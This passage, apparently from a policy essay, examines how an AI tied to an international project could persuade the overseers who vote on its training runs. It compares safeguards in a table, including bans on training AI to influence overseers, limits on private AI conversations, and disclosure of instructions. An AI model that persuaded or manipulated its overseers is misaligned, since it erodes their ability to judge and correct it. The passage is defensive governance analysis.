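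Developers can train models to refuse some kinds of persuasion. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. But arguing for a training run is a much more ordinary task, and a model that refused to do it could not explain the case for the project at all.

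The charter of an international project could go further than any of these rules by forbidding the project to train or instruct an AI to influence its overseers, and by letting inspectors search the training records for violations. Collecting tens of thousands of conversations to learn what changes minds, as in the British study, would leave plenty of evidence. The assembly could also commission a test of the chatbot before delegates use it. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that about 500 people per group were enough to detect a difference of 3 points, so a basic test with two groups would need around 1,000 members of the public. It would be cheap and quick but would not show how the chatbot affects people who rely on it for a year.

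### The designs compared

The numbers in the second column refer to the steps of the argument in the first section.

| Design | Step it blocks | Strength of evidence | Cost to speed or accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same briefing for all, on the record | 3: true statements are enough | Theory only | Fewer candid questions |
| No private AI conversations | 2: the AI persuades better than people | Indirect, from experiments on the public | Slower answers for delegates |
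| Limits on length and pace | 2 | One large experiment on the public; most of the effect remained | Less explanation per answer |
| Delay before the vote | 2 | Good evidence of fading among the public | A month or more per decision |
| Independent analysts and AI tools | 1: overseers depend on the project | Indirect, from studies of legislators | Money, and influence for unelected staff |
| Higher burden of proof | 3 | Theory only | Lost safe systems or more testing |
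| Larger majority to approve | 5: votes continue but the project shapes them | Theory only; weak without a public briefing | A minority can block a run |
| Tests fixed in advance by overseers | 3 | Theory only | Slow to adapt to new dangers |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks for inspectors | 1 and 4: overseers do not notice or correct for influence | Strong field experiment, but on incentives | Higher fees and more visits |
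| AI label | 4 | Good evidence that it does not reduce persuasion | Almost none |
| Disclosure of the AI's instructions | 4 | One experiment on the public, which halved the effect | Little, but inspectors must verify it |
| Ban on training or instructing AI to influence overseers | 2 | Untested | Audits of training, and possibly a less helpful AI |
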